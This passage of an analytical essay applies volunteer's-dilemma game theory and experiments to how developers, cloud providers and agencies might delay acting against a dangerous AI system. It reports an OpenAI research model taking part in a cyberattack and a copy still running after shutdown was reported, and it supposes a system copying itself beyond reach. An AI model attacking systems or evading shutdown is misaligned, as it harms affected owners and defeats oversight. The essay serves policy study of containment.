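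The length of the delay can be derived for the case of a steady daily loss, d. (This derivation is also original.) Say that an organisation whose cost is x gives in at time T(x). Let F(x) be the probability that a cost is below x, and f(x) the corresponding density. While the cost at which organisations give in rises by a small amount dx, each of the others acts with probability f(x)dx/(1 − F(x)). An organisation with cost x is indifferent if the expected saving from this equals the damage suffered meanwhile, which gives:

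rate at which T rises with x = (n − 1) × x × f(x)/(d × (1 − F(x)))

The waiting time for a given cost is therefore proportional to n − 1. Suppose costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 million, and d is 1 million a day. An organisation with a cost of 5 million waits 0.75 days in a pair, 3 days in a group of five and 6.8 days in a group of ten.

But the game ends when the organisation with the lowest cost gives in, and a larger group is more likely to contain one with a very low cost. Averaging T over the lowest of n costs gives:

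expected delay = (n − 1)/(nd) × average lowest cost among the n players

This is the earlier formula with the average lowest cost in place of c. The first part rises with n, from 1/2 in a pair towards 1, so it can at most double. The average lowest cost falls with n, towards the lowest cost that any player could have. Delay falls when the average lowest cost falls by a larger factor than the first part rises. In the table, the average organisation always has a cost of 10 million.

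| Players able to act (n) | All costs 10 million | Costs from 5 to 15 million | Costs from 0 to 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 days | 4.2 days | 3.3 days |
| 3 | 6.7 days | 5.0 days | 3.3 days |
| 5 | 8.0 days | 5.3 days | 2.7 days |
| 10 | 9.0 days | 5.3 days | 1.6 days |
| 100 | 9.9 days | 5.0 days | 0.2 days |

A large group acts very quickly if one of its members might be able to act at almost no cost. But if the lowest possible cost is 5 million, a hundred organisations are slower to act than two. When costs are spread evenly between the lowest and highest possible values, a very large group is faster than a pair only if the highest is more than four times the lowest.

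Published models with discounting, in which delay hurts because the benefit comes later, agree about what happens in very large groups. Li (2023), in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, restates Bliss and Nalebuff's result that, as the group grows, the share of the benefit lost to waiting approaches the lowest possible ratio of a player's cost to that player's benefit. If that ratio is 20%, the group loses about 20% of the benefit however large it gets. The loss disappears only if the lowest possible cost is zero. Li also finds that the number of players makes no difference when everyone has the same cost and benefits are spread evenly between zero and some maximum.

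Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, assume that costs can be as low as zero. They find that adding players makes each one more reluctant but raises the chance of success and leaves nobody worse off. Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg (2019), in *Preemption Contests Between Groups*, model rival groups competing for a prize that goes to the first group with a volunteer. They likewise find that larger groups may act sooner, although each member with a given cost is more reluctant. Having more rival groups also shortens the delay.

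Whether more actors would speed up the response to a dangerous AI system depends on how little an actor could lose by acting. A network firm that can suspend a customer under an ordinary abuse clause may lose almost nothing by doing so, and ten such firms would be better than two. If every possible step would bring a major lawsuit, extra actors would mostly give everyone more people to wait for.

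Organisations' reputations may also affect the order in which they act. In Li's model, at most one player has any chance of acting at the very start, and some of the others don't consider acting until later. Other things being equal, a player gives in sooner if it would lose less by acting or is more impatient. It also gives in sooner if the others think it is likely to care more, even when its actual benefit is the same as theirs. The others hold back because they expect it to act, so it has less reason to wait. A developer known for its warnings about AI might therefore act before a quieter competitor with the same private views.

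### Whether anyone can see the first act

*Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) compares the four combinations of visibility and knowledge of costs for players who start out in the same position. The table gives the effect of group size in each case.

| | Everyone's costs and benefits are known | Each player knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's acts | Players wait, and larger groups wait longer | Players with lower costs act sooner, and a larger group may be quicker |
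| Players cannot see each other's acts | Each acts at once or never, and larger groups fail more often | Each acts at once or never, and a larger group may succeed more often |

If players cannot see whether anyone has acted, they learn nothing by waiting, so the game is effectively the one-shot version. Weesie found that uncertainty about the other players can make a player more likely to volunteer. If the uncertainty is great enough, larger groups can also become more likely to succeed, which never happens in his models with known costs. Secrecy about legal exposure may therefore do less harm than expected.

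Companies' actions often become visible only after a delay. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose development of a technology raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The risk continues until both firms have stopped. But the firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices and stops too, so when the risk is high, each would prefer to stop second. If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and the disaster is certain. If they learn sooner, both stop in finite time, though each may wait for confirmation that the other has stopped first.

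Faster detection can at first make firms less likely to stop early. The paper also considers firms that suspect their rival may be the kind that never stops. At a moderate level of trust, both firms may stop immediately if checking on each other is slow. When detection is somewhat faster, they lose little by waiting for proof, so they may no longer stop immediately. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is faster still, because the rival will see it and respond almost at once. Better monitoring of AI companies could therefore lead to a period in which every company waits for proof that the others have stopped and none stops first.

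### What players learn when nobody acts

If all costs are equal and known, the players learn nothing from a week without action. They expected a random delay, and the chance that someone acts the next day is the same as it was on the first day.

Private costs change this. In the earlier example, five organisations have costs spread between 0 and 20 million. If they all follow the equilibrium, three days without action show that nobody has a cost below 5 million, so each organisation now expects the others' costs to average 12.5 million instead of 10 million. After about 15 days, they can rule out costs below 10 million. Over those 12 days or so, the combined rate at which an organisation's four counterparts act halves from 20% a day to 10%. Li proves that the group's rate of acting also falls over time in his model, partly because those who remain are increasingly likely to be players who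 would never act. An organisation that has waited two weeks for somebody else should therefore expect a longer remaining wait than it did at the start.

In Battaglini and Palfrey's model, if one volunteer is enough, somebody eventually acts as long as at least one player's cost of acting is below the value of the benefit. The game proceeds in rounds. In each round, players whose cost is below a cut-off act and the others wait. If nobody acts, everyone concludes that all the costs are above the cut-off, and the cut-off rises towards the value of the benefit in the next round. All the waste comes from delay. More frequent rounds do not eliminate it, because players are more reluctant to act in each round when the next one is closer.

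When the group needs several volunteers, a player who acts early risks that too few others will follow. Each round in which nobody volunteers makes the other players seem to have more to lose by volunteering. Participation stops for good once even the remaining player with the least to lose would be worse off going ahead. This can happen even if enough players would gain more from success than they would lose by volunteering. Battaglini and Palfrey note that such efforts can build slowly, with countries taking 810 days on average to ratify the 1992 United Nations climate convention.

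They also work out how many volunteers a very large group can require. In a group of size n, success can be almost immediate if the number required grows more slowly than n^(2/3), but everyone's expected gain shrinks to nothing if that number grows faster. On the boundary, a group eight times as large could require four times as many volunteers. A rule that requires a fixed percentage of members to act therefore fails in a large enough group. This limit is of little use for four or five cloud providers, but small groups also risk stalling.

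Players may be unsure about the danger as well as about each other. Friehe and Tabbach (2018) show in *Volunteer's Uncertainty Dilemma* that doubt about whether a situation is risky can leave a victim without help even when nobody has a reason to free ride. Potential helpers rely on their private signals and on what they expect others to do.

Silence from other organisations could add to such doubt. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI system is dangerous. It also thinks there is a 60% chance that another organisation would have acted by now if the danger were real, and that nobody would act on a false alarm. After seeing nobody act, it should lower its estimate to about 29%. If a real danger would cost it 100 million and acting costs 20 million, its ratio a rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Lowering the estimate is sound only if the others really would have been that likely to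 act. If they are all waiting for each other, their silence is very weak evidence about the system, and an agency that is reassured by it makes a mistake that the others may be making too.

### End dates and who gives in first

Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, ask who ends up doing a job that nobody wants. If the waiting could go on forever, theory gives no single answer, even when everyone knows everyone's costs, because any member could be the volunteer, as in the one-shot game.

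They obtain one answer by adding an end date, T, after which the benefit stops. A player who acts close to the end pays the full cost but enjoys the benefit only briefly. Each player therefore has a cut-off time, after which acting is no longer worthwhile. Let r be the yearly discount rate, and let B be the benefit-cost ratio, meaning the present value of solving the problem forever divided by the cost of acting. Then:

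cut-off time = T − (1/r) × ln(B/(B − 1))

A ratio of 5 corresponds to a = 0.2. With discounting at 10% a year, the cut-off comes 2.2 years before the end. For example, suppose it costs 20 million to stop damage of 10 million a year. Stopping it would save 100 million if the damage would otherwise last forever, but only 20 million, just enough to cover the cost, if the damage would stop by itself in 2.2 years.

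In one example, the developer will retire a harmful system in ten years anyway. The developer has a benefit-cost ratio of 5, the agency 3 and the cloud provider 2. Their cut-offs, after which they no longer have a reason to act, fall at 7.8, 5.9 and 3.1 years. After 5.9 years, only the developer still has a reason to act, and since it has nobody left to wait for, it acts at once. Shortly before 5.9 years, the agency knows the developer is about to act, so it would rather put up with a few more days of damage than act itself. The developer therefore can't count on the agency at that point either, so it acts then. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier moment, back to the first day. The developer, which has the latest cut-off, therefore acts immediately, and the other two never act.

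Other things equal, the volunteer is the player who has the highest benefit-cost ratio, is the most impatient, or will enjoy the benefit longest. Bilodeau and Slivinski remark that professors close to retirement are less likely to chair a department. By the same logic, an agency head about to leave office or a company about to run out of money is less likely to act first.

Weesie reached a similar conclusion in 1993 in a different way. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020), a paper on cryptocurrency security, summarises his result that if the benefit shrinks over time and the players have unequal, known costs, the one with the lowest cost volunteers immediately. Both results support the view that the strongest actor will volunteer, but they assume everyone knows who that is. The induction also requires each player to trust the others to follow a long chain of reasoning about dates that may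 be years away.

The end-date model fits some AI harms, such as a system steadily leaking customer data until its planned replacement. It fits loss of control much less well. Suppose everyone knows that on day 30 the system will have copied itself beyond anyone's reach. Acting on day 29 prevents as much harm as acting on day 1, so acting stays worthwhile until the last moment. Nobody becomes unwilling to act before then, so the induction has no starting point.

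If waiting does no harm before day 30, each organisation does best to wait until the last moment. They then face the one-shot game, in which five organisations with a = 0.2 fail 13.4% of the time. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020) reports that models of group contributions also predict delay when players know the moment of disaster. But a known deadline is slightly safer here than an unpredictable disaster with a constant daily risk, which the same five organisations would fail to prevent 16.7% of the time. This comparison assumes that acting at the last moment works, which is a strong assumption for a provider that has never tried to disconnect such a system.

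Smaller losses along the way help prevent the disaster. If the system also costs each organisation 1 million a day before the deadline, and acting costs 20 million, the five have a reason to act early. In a model that combines these daily losses with the one-shot game at the end, somebody acts before day 30 about 85% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to about 2%. A system that does no visible harm until it is too late is therefore more dangerous than one that does the same final damage but causes smaller losses first.

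The induction can also start again if the organisations have different deadlines for acting. Suppose a court order takes ten days, so the agency must start by day 20, while the provider can disconnect the machines up to day 30. After day 20 only the provider can act, and it will because c is less than L, so the agency can leave the job to it. If each day of waiting carries some loss or risk, the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, as it did with the retirement date, and the provider acts on the first day. The organisation that can act fastest ends up with the job, even if c is lower for others. As with the cut-offs, this works only if both sides know how long each would take.

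All these models assume that every player would rather have somebody else act. Bilodeau and Slivinski point out that without this assumption, someone may take on a job just to keep another person from doing it. A developer could easily be in that position. It loses its customers whoever disconnects the system, but by acting first it can save its records and choose which services to close. If it expects the agency to step in soon, it gains very little by waiting and may hurry to act first.

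## What people and language models do in experiments

The models so far assume that players calculate exactly and care only about their own results. Experimenters have tested the predictions on students, online workers and language models, usually with a few dollars or euros at stake for the human players. In many tests, each person is less likely to volunteer in a larger group, as the theory predicts. But larger groups also tend to end up with no volunteer less often, which the standard formula rules out when everyone has the same cost of volunteering.

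### Larger groups fail less often

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play the one-shot game for money in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12, over 20 rounds. People volunteered less often in larger groups. But the share of rounds in which nobody volunteered was also lower in larger groups, although theory predicts that it should be higher.

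Their explanation is that people choose noisily. A player usually takes the option with the better average result, but sometimes takes the other one because of a mistake, a mood or a motive that the experimenter can't see. The closer the two options are in value, the more often this happens. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player's choices contain such noise, and all the players allow for the noise in everyone else's. A common version of the model gives:

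chance of acting = 1/(1 + e^((c − L × q^(n−1))/μ))

As before, q is the chance that another player waits, so L × q^(n−1) is the average loss from waiting. The new quantity, μ, sets the amount of noise in players' choices. If μ is close to zero, players nearly always choose the option with the smaller average loss, and the result is close to the standard equilibrium. If μ is very large, they choose each option about half the time.

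The table applies this to the opening example, with c at 20 million dollars, L at 100 million and μ at 20 million. (The value of μ is only an illustration.)

| Players able to act (n) | Nobody acts, standard formula | Each acts, with noise | Nobody acts, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 66% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 53% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 41% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 31% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 19.7% | 27% | almost 0% |

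In a group of a hundred, a player can be nearly certain that somebody else will act, so acting wastes 20 million. A player who never made mistakes would almost always wait. A noisy player still acts 27% of the time, and that rate can't fall further in larger groups because acting never wastes more than 20 million. The number of volunteers therefore grows with the group, so noise makes a large group much more reliable, although it makes a pair less reliable.

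Goeree and colleagues also found that some people volunteered far more than others, and they fitted a second model in which players differ in how inclined they are to volunteer. Both models predict that large groups will rarely fail, but they would apply differently to real organisations because mistakes and generosity have different causes.

In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia make a single decision, so they could not learn as people can over twenty rounds. They were in groups of 3 to about 100, and everyone in a group received 10 euros if at least one member volunteered. Volunteering cost 5 euros in some groups and 8 in others, so a was 0.5 or 0.8. The table compares the share who volunteered with the share the standard formula predicts.

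| Group size | Cost 5 euros, observed | Cost 5 euros, predicted | Cost 8 euros, observed | Cost 8 euros, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | 0.6% |
| About 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

The theory predicts volunteering well in groups of three at the lower cost, but badly in almost every other condition. The volunteering rate did not fall steadily as groups grew beyond 15 people, and the higher cost made a statistically significant difference only in groups of three. All 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, compared with 67% of the groups of three at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. Only one group of 39 and one of about 100 were tested at each cost, but the rates at which individuals volunteered are based on hundreds of separate decisions.

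In the group of 103, about 22 people volunteered and paid 5 euros each, although one volunteer would have been enough to secure the benefit for everyone. The groups of about 100 still earned 86% to 90% of the most they could have earned, because the extra fees were small compared with the benefit that every member received.

In the largest test, reported in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people through a German online labour market and paid each of them 0.90 euros to rate 30 forum comments for hate speech. They then told the workers that their team needed one person to rate 30 more. If anyone agreed, every team member would receive a bonus of 0.90 euros. Teams had 3, 30 or 300 members, and between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered at each size. A repeat with 2,733 workers gave almost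 the same rates.

The workers understood the offer, and about 93% could recall the size of their team afterwards. When the bonus depended only on a worker's own effort, 68% agreed to do the second batch, and when there was no bonus, 27% did. So the work was a burden, and team members did free ride to some extent, but no more in a team of 300 than in a team of three. In a team of 300, more than 150 people did work that one person could have done.

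This is partly because people misjudged their colleagues. In teams of 30 and 300, somebody else was practically certain to volunteer, but the average worker put the chance at about 70%. Workers who thought a colleague was more likely to volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, which is the reverse of free riding. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people did not want to look lazy, to themselves or to the employer, by doing less than they thought normal.

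They also suggest that a useful task makes people think less about strategy. In a further experiment with 338 people, they told some that nobody would use the extra ratings. Of these people, 72% volunteered in teams of three and 55% in teams of 30, a significant drop. When they stressed to others that researchers would use the ratings, 73% volunteered in teams of three and 64% in teams of 30, and the drop was not significant. This is weak evidence for the suggestion, because if the four conditions were about equal in size, each had only some 85 people, and chance alone could easily explain why one drop was 17 points and the other 9.

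### Waiting for someone else

Group size should also affect when people act. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) simulated an emergency in the laboratory by having a victim lose money as time passed. There were one, two or four bystanders, and any one of them could stop the loss by paying a fixed cost. The bystanders knew exactly how much the victim stood to lose, so, unlike the witness in the Genovese case, they could not fail to recognise the emergency.

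Most people who were alone with the victim helped immediately. With two bystanders, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited even longer. A weaker sense of duty in a crowd might explain why people help less often, but Campos-Mercade argues that it can't explain why they help later. Someone who feels no duty has no reason to help at all, so people who helped after a delay were probably hoping that someone else would help first.

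Victims nevertheless received help sooner and more often when more bystanders were present, contrary to the prediction of a model in which all bystanders are alike. The bystanders differed, since about 30% of participants never helped in any round. At that rate, the chance that a group contains only people who never help is 30% with one bystander, 9% with two, and less than 1% with four. Willing helpers act more slowly in a larger group, but the group is much less likely to have none.

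In an experiment from *Why Women Volunteer for Tasks That Don't Lead to Promotions* (Babcock, Recalde and Vesterlund, 2018), groups of three had two minutes in which one member could click a button. Delay cost nothing. If nobody clicked, each member received 1 dollar. If somebody did, the volunteer received 1.25 dollars and the other two received 2 dollars each. Volunteering cost 0.75 dollars and prevented a loss of 1 dollar, so a was 0.75.

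In theory, players who know the deadline and lose nothing by waiting should wait until the last moment and then play the one-shot game, in which only 35% of these groups would have a volunteer. Most volunteers did come forward in the final seconds, but 84% of the groups had one, far more than predicted. The other 16% had no volunteer, although their members had two minutes, could see the clock and would all have gained if any one of them had clicked.

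Women in mixed groups volunteered 48% more often than men. Greater generosity doesn't seem to be the reason, because men and women volunteered equally often in single-sex groups. Babcock and colleagues conclude that everyone expected women to volunteer, so men held back and women stepped in. In Schelling's terms, sex worked as a focal point. Players used it to predict who would act, though it had nothing to do with who would lose least by acting. Companies and agencies may settle on a volunteer for equally poor reasons, such as who handled the last incident.

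In a third version, a manager publicly asked one member of the group to volunteer. Men agreed 51% of the time and women 76%. When nobody was asked, 84% of the three-person groups had one volunteer, so the average player volunteered in about 28% of rounds. The comparison is rough because a round ended as soon as someone volunteered, but a direct request seems to have made people much more likely to volunteer.

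Otsubo and Rapoport studied a game with a fixed end date in groups of nine. According to Kopányi-Peuker, the players volunteered earlier than the equilibrium predicted, and the cost of volunteering changed their behaviour in the expected direction.

### When one player has a lower cost

When players have unequal costs of acting, there are two conflicting predictions about who will act. In the mixed equilibrium, the player with the lowest cost is the least likely to act. Under Diekmann's alternative, that player acts alone and the rest wait.

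Przepiorka and Diekmann tested both with 252 students in Zurich. In each round, one player could steal 50 units from each of two or five others. Any victim could pay to punish the thief, and a single punishment returned the money to all the victims. In some groups any victim who punished paid 25 units, while in others one "strong" victim would pay 25 and the rest 35. Everyone could see these costs, and the computer reassigned the roles each round.

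When costs were equal, the individual punishment rate fell from 47% with two victims to 24% with five. The formula predicts 50% and 16%. As in the other experiments, the larger groups did not fail more often.

When costs differed, the strong victim punished 88% of the time in pairs, and weaker victims hardly ever did. In the mixed equilibrium for those pairs, the strong victim punishes only 30% of the time and the weak one 50%, so the result clearly favours Diekmann's alternative. Groups with a strong victim also recovered their money more often than groups with equal costs, even though most of their members faced a higher cost.

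The strong victim's rate was lower with five victims, at 73%. It rose with practice to 84% in the last five of the 15 rounds, when it no longer differed significantly from the rate in pairs (90%). Przepiorka and Diekmann had not planned this comparison and present it as a first indication. They think people in bigger groups took longer to notice that one of them had a lower cost, although this was in the instructions.

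A strong victim may also deter theft. In a second set of 15 rounds, where a punished thief lost a further 60 units, thieves facing groups of five victims stole less often if one victim was strong than if all had equal costs. A developer might likewise take more care if it knew which agency would shut its system down.

*Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma* (Healy and Pate, 2009) varied the costs differently. In each round, 144 students in Los Angeles each received 1 dollar if someone in their group volunteered and 0.20 dollars if nobody did. Volunteering cost either 0.20 or 0.60 dollars, so a, the ratio of cost to benefit, was 0.25 or 0.75. The table shows the results for pairs who knew both members' costs.

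| Own cost | Partner's cost | Mixed equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 75% | 51% |
| Low | High | 25% | 92% |
| High | Low | 75% | 16% |
| High | High | 25% | 37% |

In the two middle rows, people did almost the reverse of what the mixed equilibrium predicts. In the first row, they volunteered much less often than predicted. If partners chose independently, two low-cost players both waited 24% of the time, compared with 6% in theory. When a low-cost player was paired with a high-cost one, both waited only 7% of the time. Raising one partner's cost thus made it more likely that someone would volunteer, because it was clearer who should.

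The same pattern was weaker in groups of six. Low-cost players volunteered 53% of the time when at least one other member had a high cost, and high-cost players volunteered 7% of the time when at least one other member had a low cost. Several members could share the low cost, so it no longer identified one person.

When everyone in the group had a low cost, people who knew this volunteered about 33 percentage points less often than people who knew only their own cost. This agrees with Weesie's finding that uncertainty about the others can make a player more willing to act. So publishing each organisation's legal exposure would help if one of them clearly had less to lose, but could make action less likely if several had equally little to lose.

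Who volunteers can depend on who is most competent, as well as on who loses least by acting. Przepiorka and Diekmann describe a field experiment in which people heard someone fall from a ladder. Students were less likely to help when another person was present, but trained nurses helped as often as people who were alone.

### People who want to be the one to act

In the standard game, everyone would rather somebody else acted. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, designed an experiment to find people who don't have this preference. They put students in groups of two to eight. One member of each group received nothing, and the others received 10 dollars each. Any of the others could offer to give up c dollars, and the player with nothing would then receive 10 dollars minus c. In some sessions c was 1 dollar, and in others it was 4. Only the first to offer would pay.

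The players had 30 seconds to offer to help the unlucky player at their own expense. They could offer at the first possible instant, at the last, at some point in between or not at all, and nobody learned what the others had done until later. An offer at the last instant helps the unlucky player just as much as an early one and gives everyone else the chance to pay first, so someone who offers at the first instant seems to want to be the one who pays. Bergstrom and colleagues call such people "let-me-do-it" types.

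"No-not-me" types would rather leave the deed undone than do it themselves. Their share is the proportion of players who refused when nobody else in the group could help. "Last-resort" types will pay if they must but hope someone else will. In some sessions, the experimenters announced that at the end they would tell the whole room who had paid.

| | 1 dollar, anonymous | 1 dollar, named | 4 dollars, anonymous | 4 dollars, named |
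|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let-me-do-it | 22% | 36% | 15% | 19% |
| Last-resort | 38% | 29% | 15% | 23% |
| No-not-me | 21% | 17% | 40% | 42% |

(Most of the remaining players offered at some point in between.)

The share who offered at the first instant did not change significantly with the number of possible helpers, as one would expect if these people were not thinking about free riding. When asked afterwards, most of them said they would rather pay than let someone else pay, but only about half said so when the cost was 4 dollars and the payer would be named. Students on the bone marrow register were 14 percentage points more likely than others to offer at the first instant, but only 23 students were on it and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Blood donors were more likely to offer at the last instant. Bergstrom and colleagues think eager volunteers also explain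 why projects such as Wikipedia and Linux survive even though so many users could leave the work to others.

If a share s of the population always acts, the chance that a group of n contains none of these people is (1 − s)^n. With s at 15%, that is 44% for a group of five but only 4% for a group of twenty. The other players may respond by free riding more, so the table gives the chance that nobody acts under the pessimistic assumption that all of them calculate exactly, know s and have a = 0.2.

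| Players able to act (n) | No let-me-do-it types | 15% let-me-do-it types | 36% let-me-do-it types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 13.4% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 18.4% | 3.9% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 19.4% | 0.03% | almost 0% |

Eager players, like Guha's cautious ones, make failure less likely only once the group is so large that the others never act. When 15% of players are eager volunteers, the others stop acting once the group reaches eleven players.

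Five organisations that can cut off an AI system would therefore gain little from a 15% chance that any one of them is eager. But hundreds of employees may know enough to raise an alarm, and a group that large almost certainly includes an eager volunteer. The calculation therefore gives more reason to expect that someone will expose a dangerous system than that someone will shut it down.

### Language models as players

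Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, and an agent that reviews another's work could be the first to notice something dangerous. If reporting the problem takes time or effort that its instructions tell it to save, the agent faces a volunteer's dilemma over whether to report it or leave that to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) identifies diffusion of responsibility as one way a team of agents can go wrong. It concludes that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent this, which is similar to what Naumov and Tao concluded a year earlier.

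*Coopshift* had copies of small open-weight models (at most 8 billion parameters) play the volunteer's dilemma against each other for 200 rounds. It compared three stages of training in each of seven model families: the raw model, the model trained on example answers, and that model trained further on preferences or rewards. The table shows how often models that could see the last 40 rounds volunteered at the lowest and highest costs.

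| Stage of training | a = 0.125 | a = 0.875 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 81% | 70% |
| Trained on examples | 52% | 42% |
| Trained further on preferences or rewards | 46% | 34% |

At all three stages of training, the model volunteered less when volunteering cost more, but the effect was small. For three players choosing once, the standard formula gives a drop in the volunteering rate from 65% to 6% over the same range of costs. The training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant had a much larger effect, making the model volunteer less in repeated play.

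A single-decision test could hide part of this. Models with the further training volunteered about 3 percentage points more often on average than those trained only on examples when asked to choose once, but 7 points less often after many rounds with copies of themselves. Repeated play shifted the gap in this direction in all seven model families.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in imagined groups of 3 to 10. The experimenters assigned every player a public announcement that it would or would not volunteer. The model saw every announcement, including its own, and then chose privately whether to volunteer. A volunteer received 0, a free rider received 1, and everyone lost 5 if nobody volunteered, so *a* was 1/6.

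On average the models broke between 35% and 41% of their announcements, with no trend as the groups grew. These figures don't measure how often the models volunteered. Breaking an announcement can be the best choice for a model that believes the other announcements and considers only its own payoff. Such a model should drop out whenever someone else has promised to volunteer, and volunteer when nobody has. In the cases the experiment used, that policy breaks exactly half of the announcements at every group size. GPT-5-mini followed it perfectly in groups of three, four and five.

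If every player in a group of three followed that policy, which is the most capable reply to the announcements, nobody would act when two of them had promised to volunteer. Each of the two would see the other's promise and drop out, and the third would see two promises and stay out. Another model, Qwen3-235B, had the opposite fault in groups of three and four. It kept every announcement, even when it had announced that it would not volunteer and nobody else had promised to.

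*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) examined a related task in which agents can pay for information that their team needs. In teams of ten, one model still bought the information 96% of the time. But the team succeeded only if all ten agents chose correctly, which happened 69% of the time, close to the 66% expected if each agent independently chose correctly 96% of the time. Another model, Muse Spark 1.1, bought and passed on information less often as the team grew. A company can't assume that one model will behave like another in a team. Newer models have also replaced many of those in these tests.

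### From a few dollars to companies and governments

The most encouraging laboratory finding, that large groups rarely fail, is also the least likely to carry over. If noise explains it, it depends on how large the noise is compared with the cost of acting. A board deciding whether to give up 20 million dollars will take legal advice and check the figures, so it will probably make fewer errors than a student who loses a few dollars by clicking the wrong button. In the noisy version of the opening example, reducing μ from 20 million to 2 million restores most of the standard result that larger groups fail more often. The chance that nobody acts is then 5% in a pair, 12% in a group of five and 14% in a group of ten.

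People may also be less generous when the stakes are larger than in a laboratory. When helping cost 4 dollars instead of 1, the share of students who refused to help even if no one else could do so roughly doubled, and the share who were eager to help fell. Directors also spend other people's money and have to justify it to shareholders, so an eager director has less freedom to act than an eager student in a laboratory. Public recognition could make leaders more willing to act, because a company may gain customers, or a minister votes, by being the one who acted. In the laboratory, however, recognition raised the eager share by 14 points when helping was cheap and by only 4 when it was expensive.

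These experiments also seem to weaken the theory's prediction that free riding hardly matters when everyone stands to lose everything. That prediction relies on people acting very often when acting costs little compared with the loss, but low-cost pairs in Healy and Pate's study acted 51% of the time instead of the predicted 75%. Even among online workers whose bonus depended on nobody else, 32% turned down the extra work, though some may have valued their time at more than 0.90 euros. Organisations facing a real catastrophe would have far stronger reasons to act than people who might lose less than a dollar. But the formula gives a failure rate of 0.018% for five organisations with a = 0.001, which would require a precision that nobody has observed in people.

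The effect of unequal costs is more likely to carry over to organisations facing a dangerous AI system. It was large, it appeared in two laboratories with different games, and the evidence from nurses suggests that it also occurs outside the laboratory. It requires only that each actor can see who has the least to lose, and it doesn't depend on kindness or mistakes. The waiting that Babcock and colleagues observed should carry over too, since calculating organisations have even more reason than students to use all the time available. Several organisations capable of acting against an AI system could all wait for the last safe moment, which none of them can identify as precisely as a player watching a two-minute clock.

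The experiments differ from an AI emergency in two ways. The players knew what they would lose if nobody acted, while organisations would be arguing about whether the system was dangerous at all. Many players could also practise. In the groups of five in Zurich, the strong victim needed about ten rounds to start acting reliably, but the developer, the cloud provider and the agency may get only one chance.

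## What it costs to shut down or contain a system

The opening example's figures, 20 million dollars for c and 100 million for L, were only illustrations. In practice, the least disruptive way to stop an AI system is to pause an experiment, which may delay research by a few days. One of the most disruptive is to cut off a country's electricity, which would kill people. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the possible responses into three classes by the severity of the incident that would justify them. Class 0 responses disrupt one data centre at most. Class 1 responses restrict important infrastructure, for example by closing a whole cloud region or part of the internet. Class 2 responses shut down critical infrastructure, such as the power supply, over a wide area. Gruetzemacher intends each class to be roughly ten times as severe as the one before.

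The table applies his classes to seven actions, roughly from cheapest to dearest.

| Action | Class | Who could do it alone | Who bears most of the damage | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a model | 0 | The developer | The developer and its users | Yes, if the developer controls every copy |
| Cutting off a cloud customer | 0 | The provider | The customer | Yes, if the system runs nowhere else |
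| Ordering a withdrawal | 0 or 1 | A government with authority over the developer | The developer and its users | Yes, if the developer still has control |
| Releasing an AI system to hunt another | 1 | Anyone who has built one | Owners of the computers it enters | Unknown |
| Shutting down networks | 1 | A government, in its own country | Everyone who relies on the network | It may slow the spread |
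| Shutting down power | 2 | A government or grid operator, in its own area | The whole population | For as long as the power stays off |
| Electromagnetic pulse | 2 | A state with nuclear weapons | Everyone below, and perhaps many others | Uncertain |

### Suspending one model or one customer

A developer can suspend its own model without anyone's permission. If the model is still in research, the main drawback is delay. In July 2026 OpenAI stopped all training and use of an internal research model that had taken part in a cyberattack, and of the models derived from it. OpenAI had never planned to release the model, so no customer lost a service. Suspending a released model hurts the developer more, because paying users lose access and may switch to a competitor.

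Suspension works only if the developer finds every copy. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with that family of models. But six days later they found another version still running in the company's own systems, where copies should be easiest to find.

A cloud provider can also act alone by suspending the machines a customer rents. The provider loses the customer's fees and may face a claim for breach of contract, while the customer loses everything it was running there. The customer may also be innocent. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in the July attack, OpenAI's agents worked partly from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured. Suspending the application would have punished a customer whose only fault was carelessness, and the agents would still have had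 their other routes to the internet.

### A government that acts first

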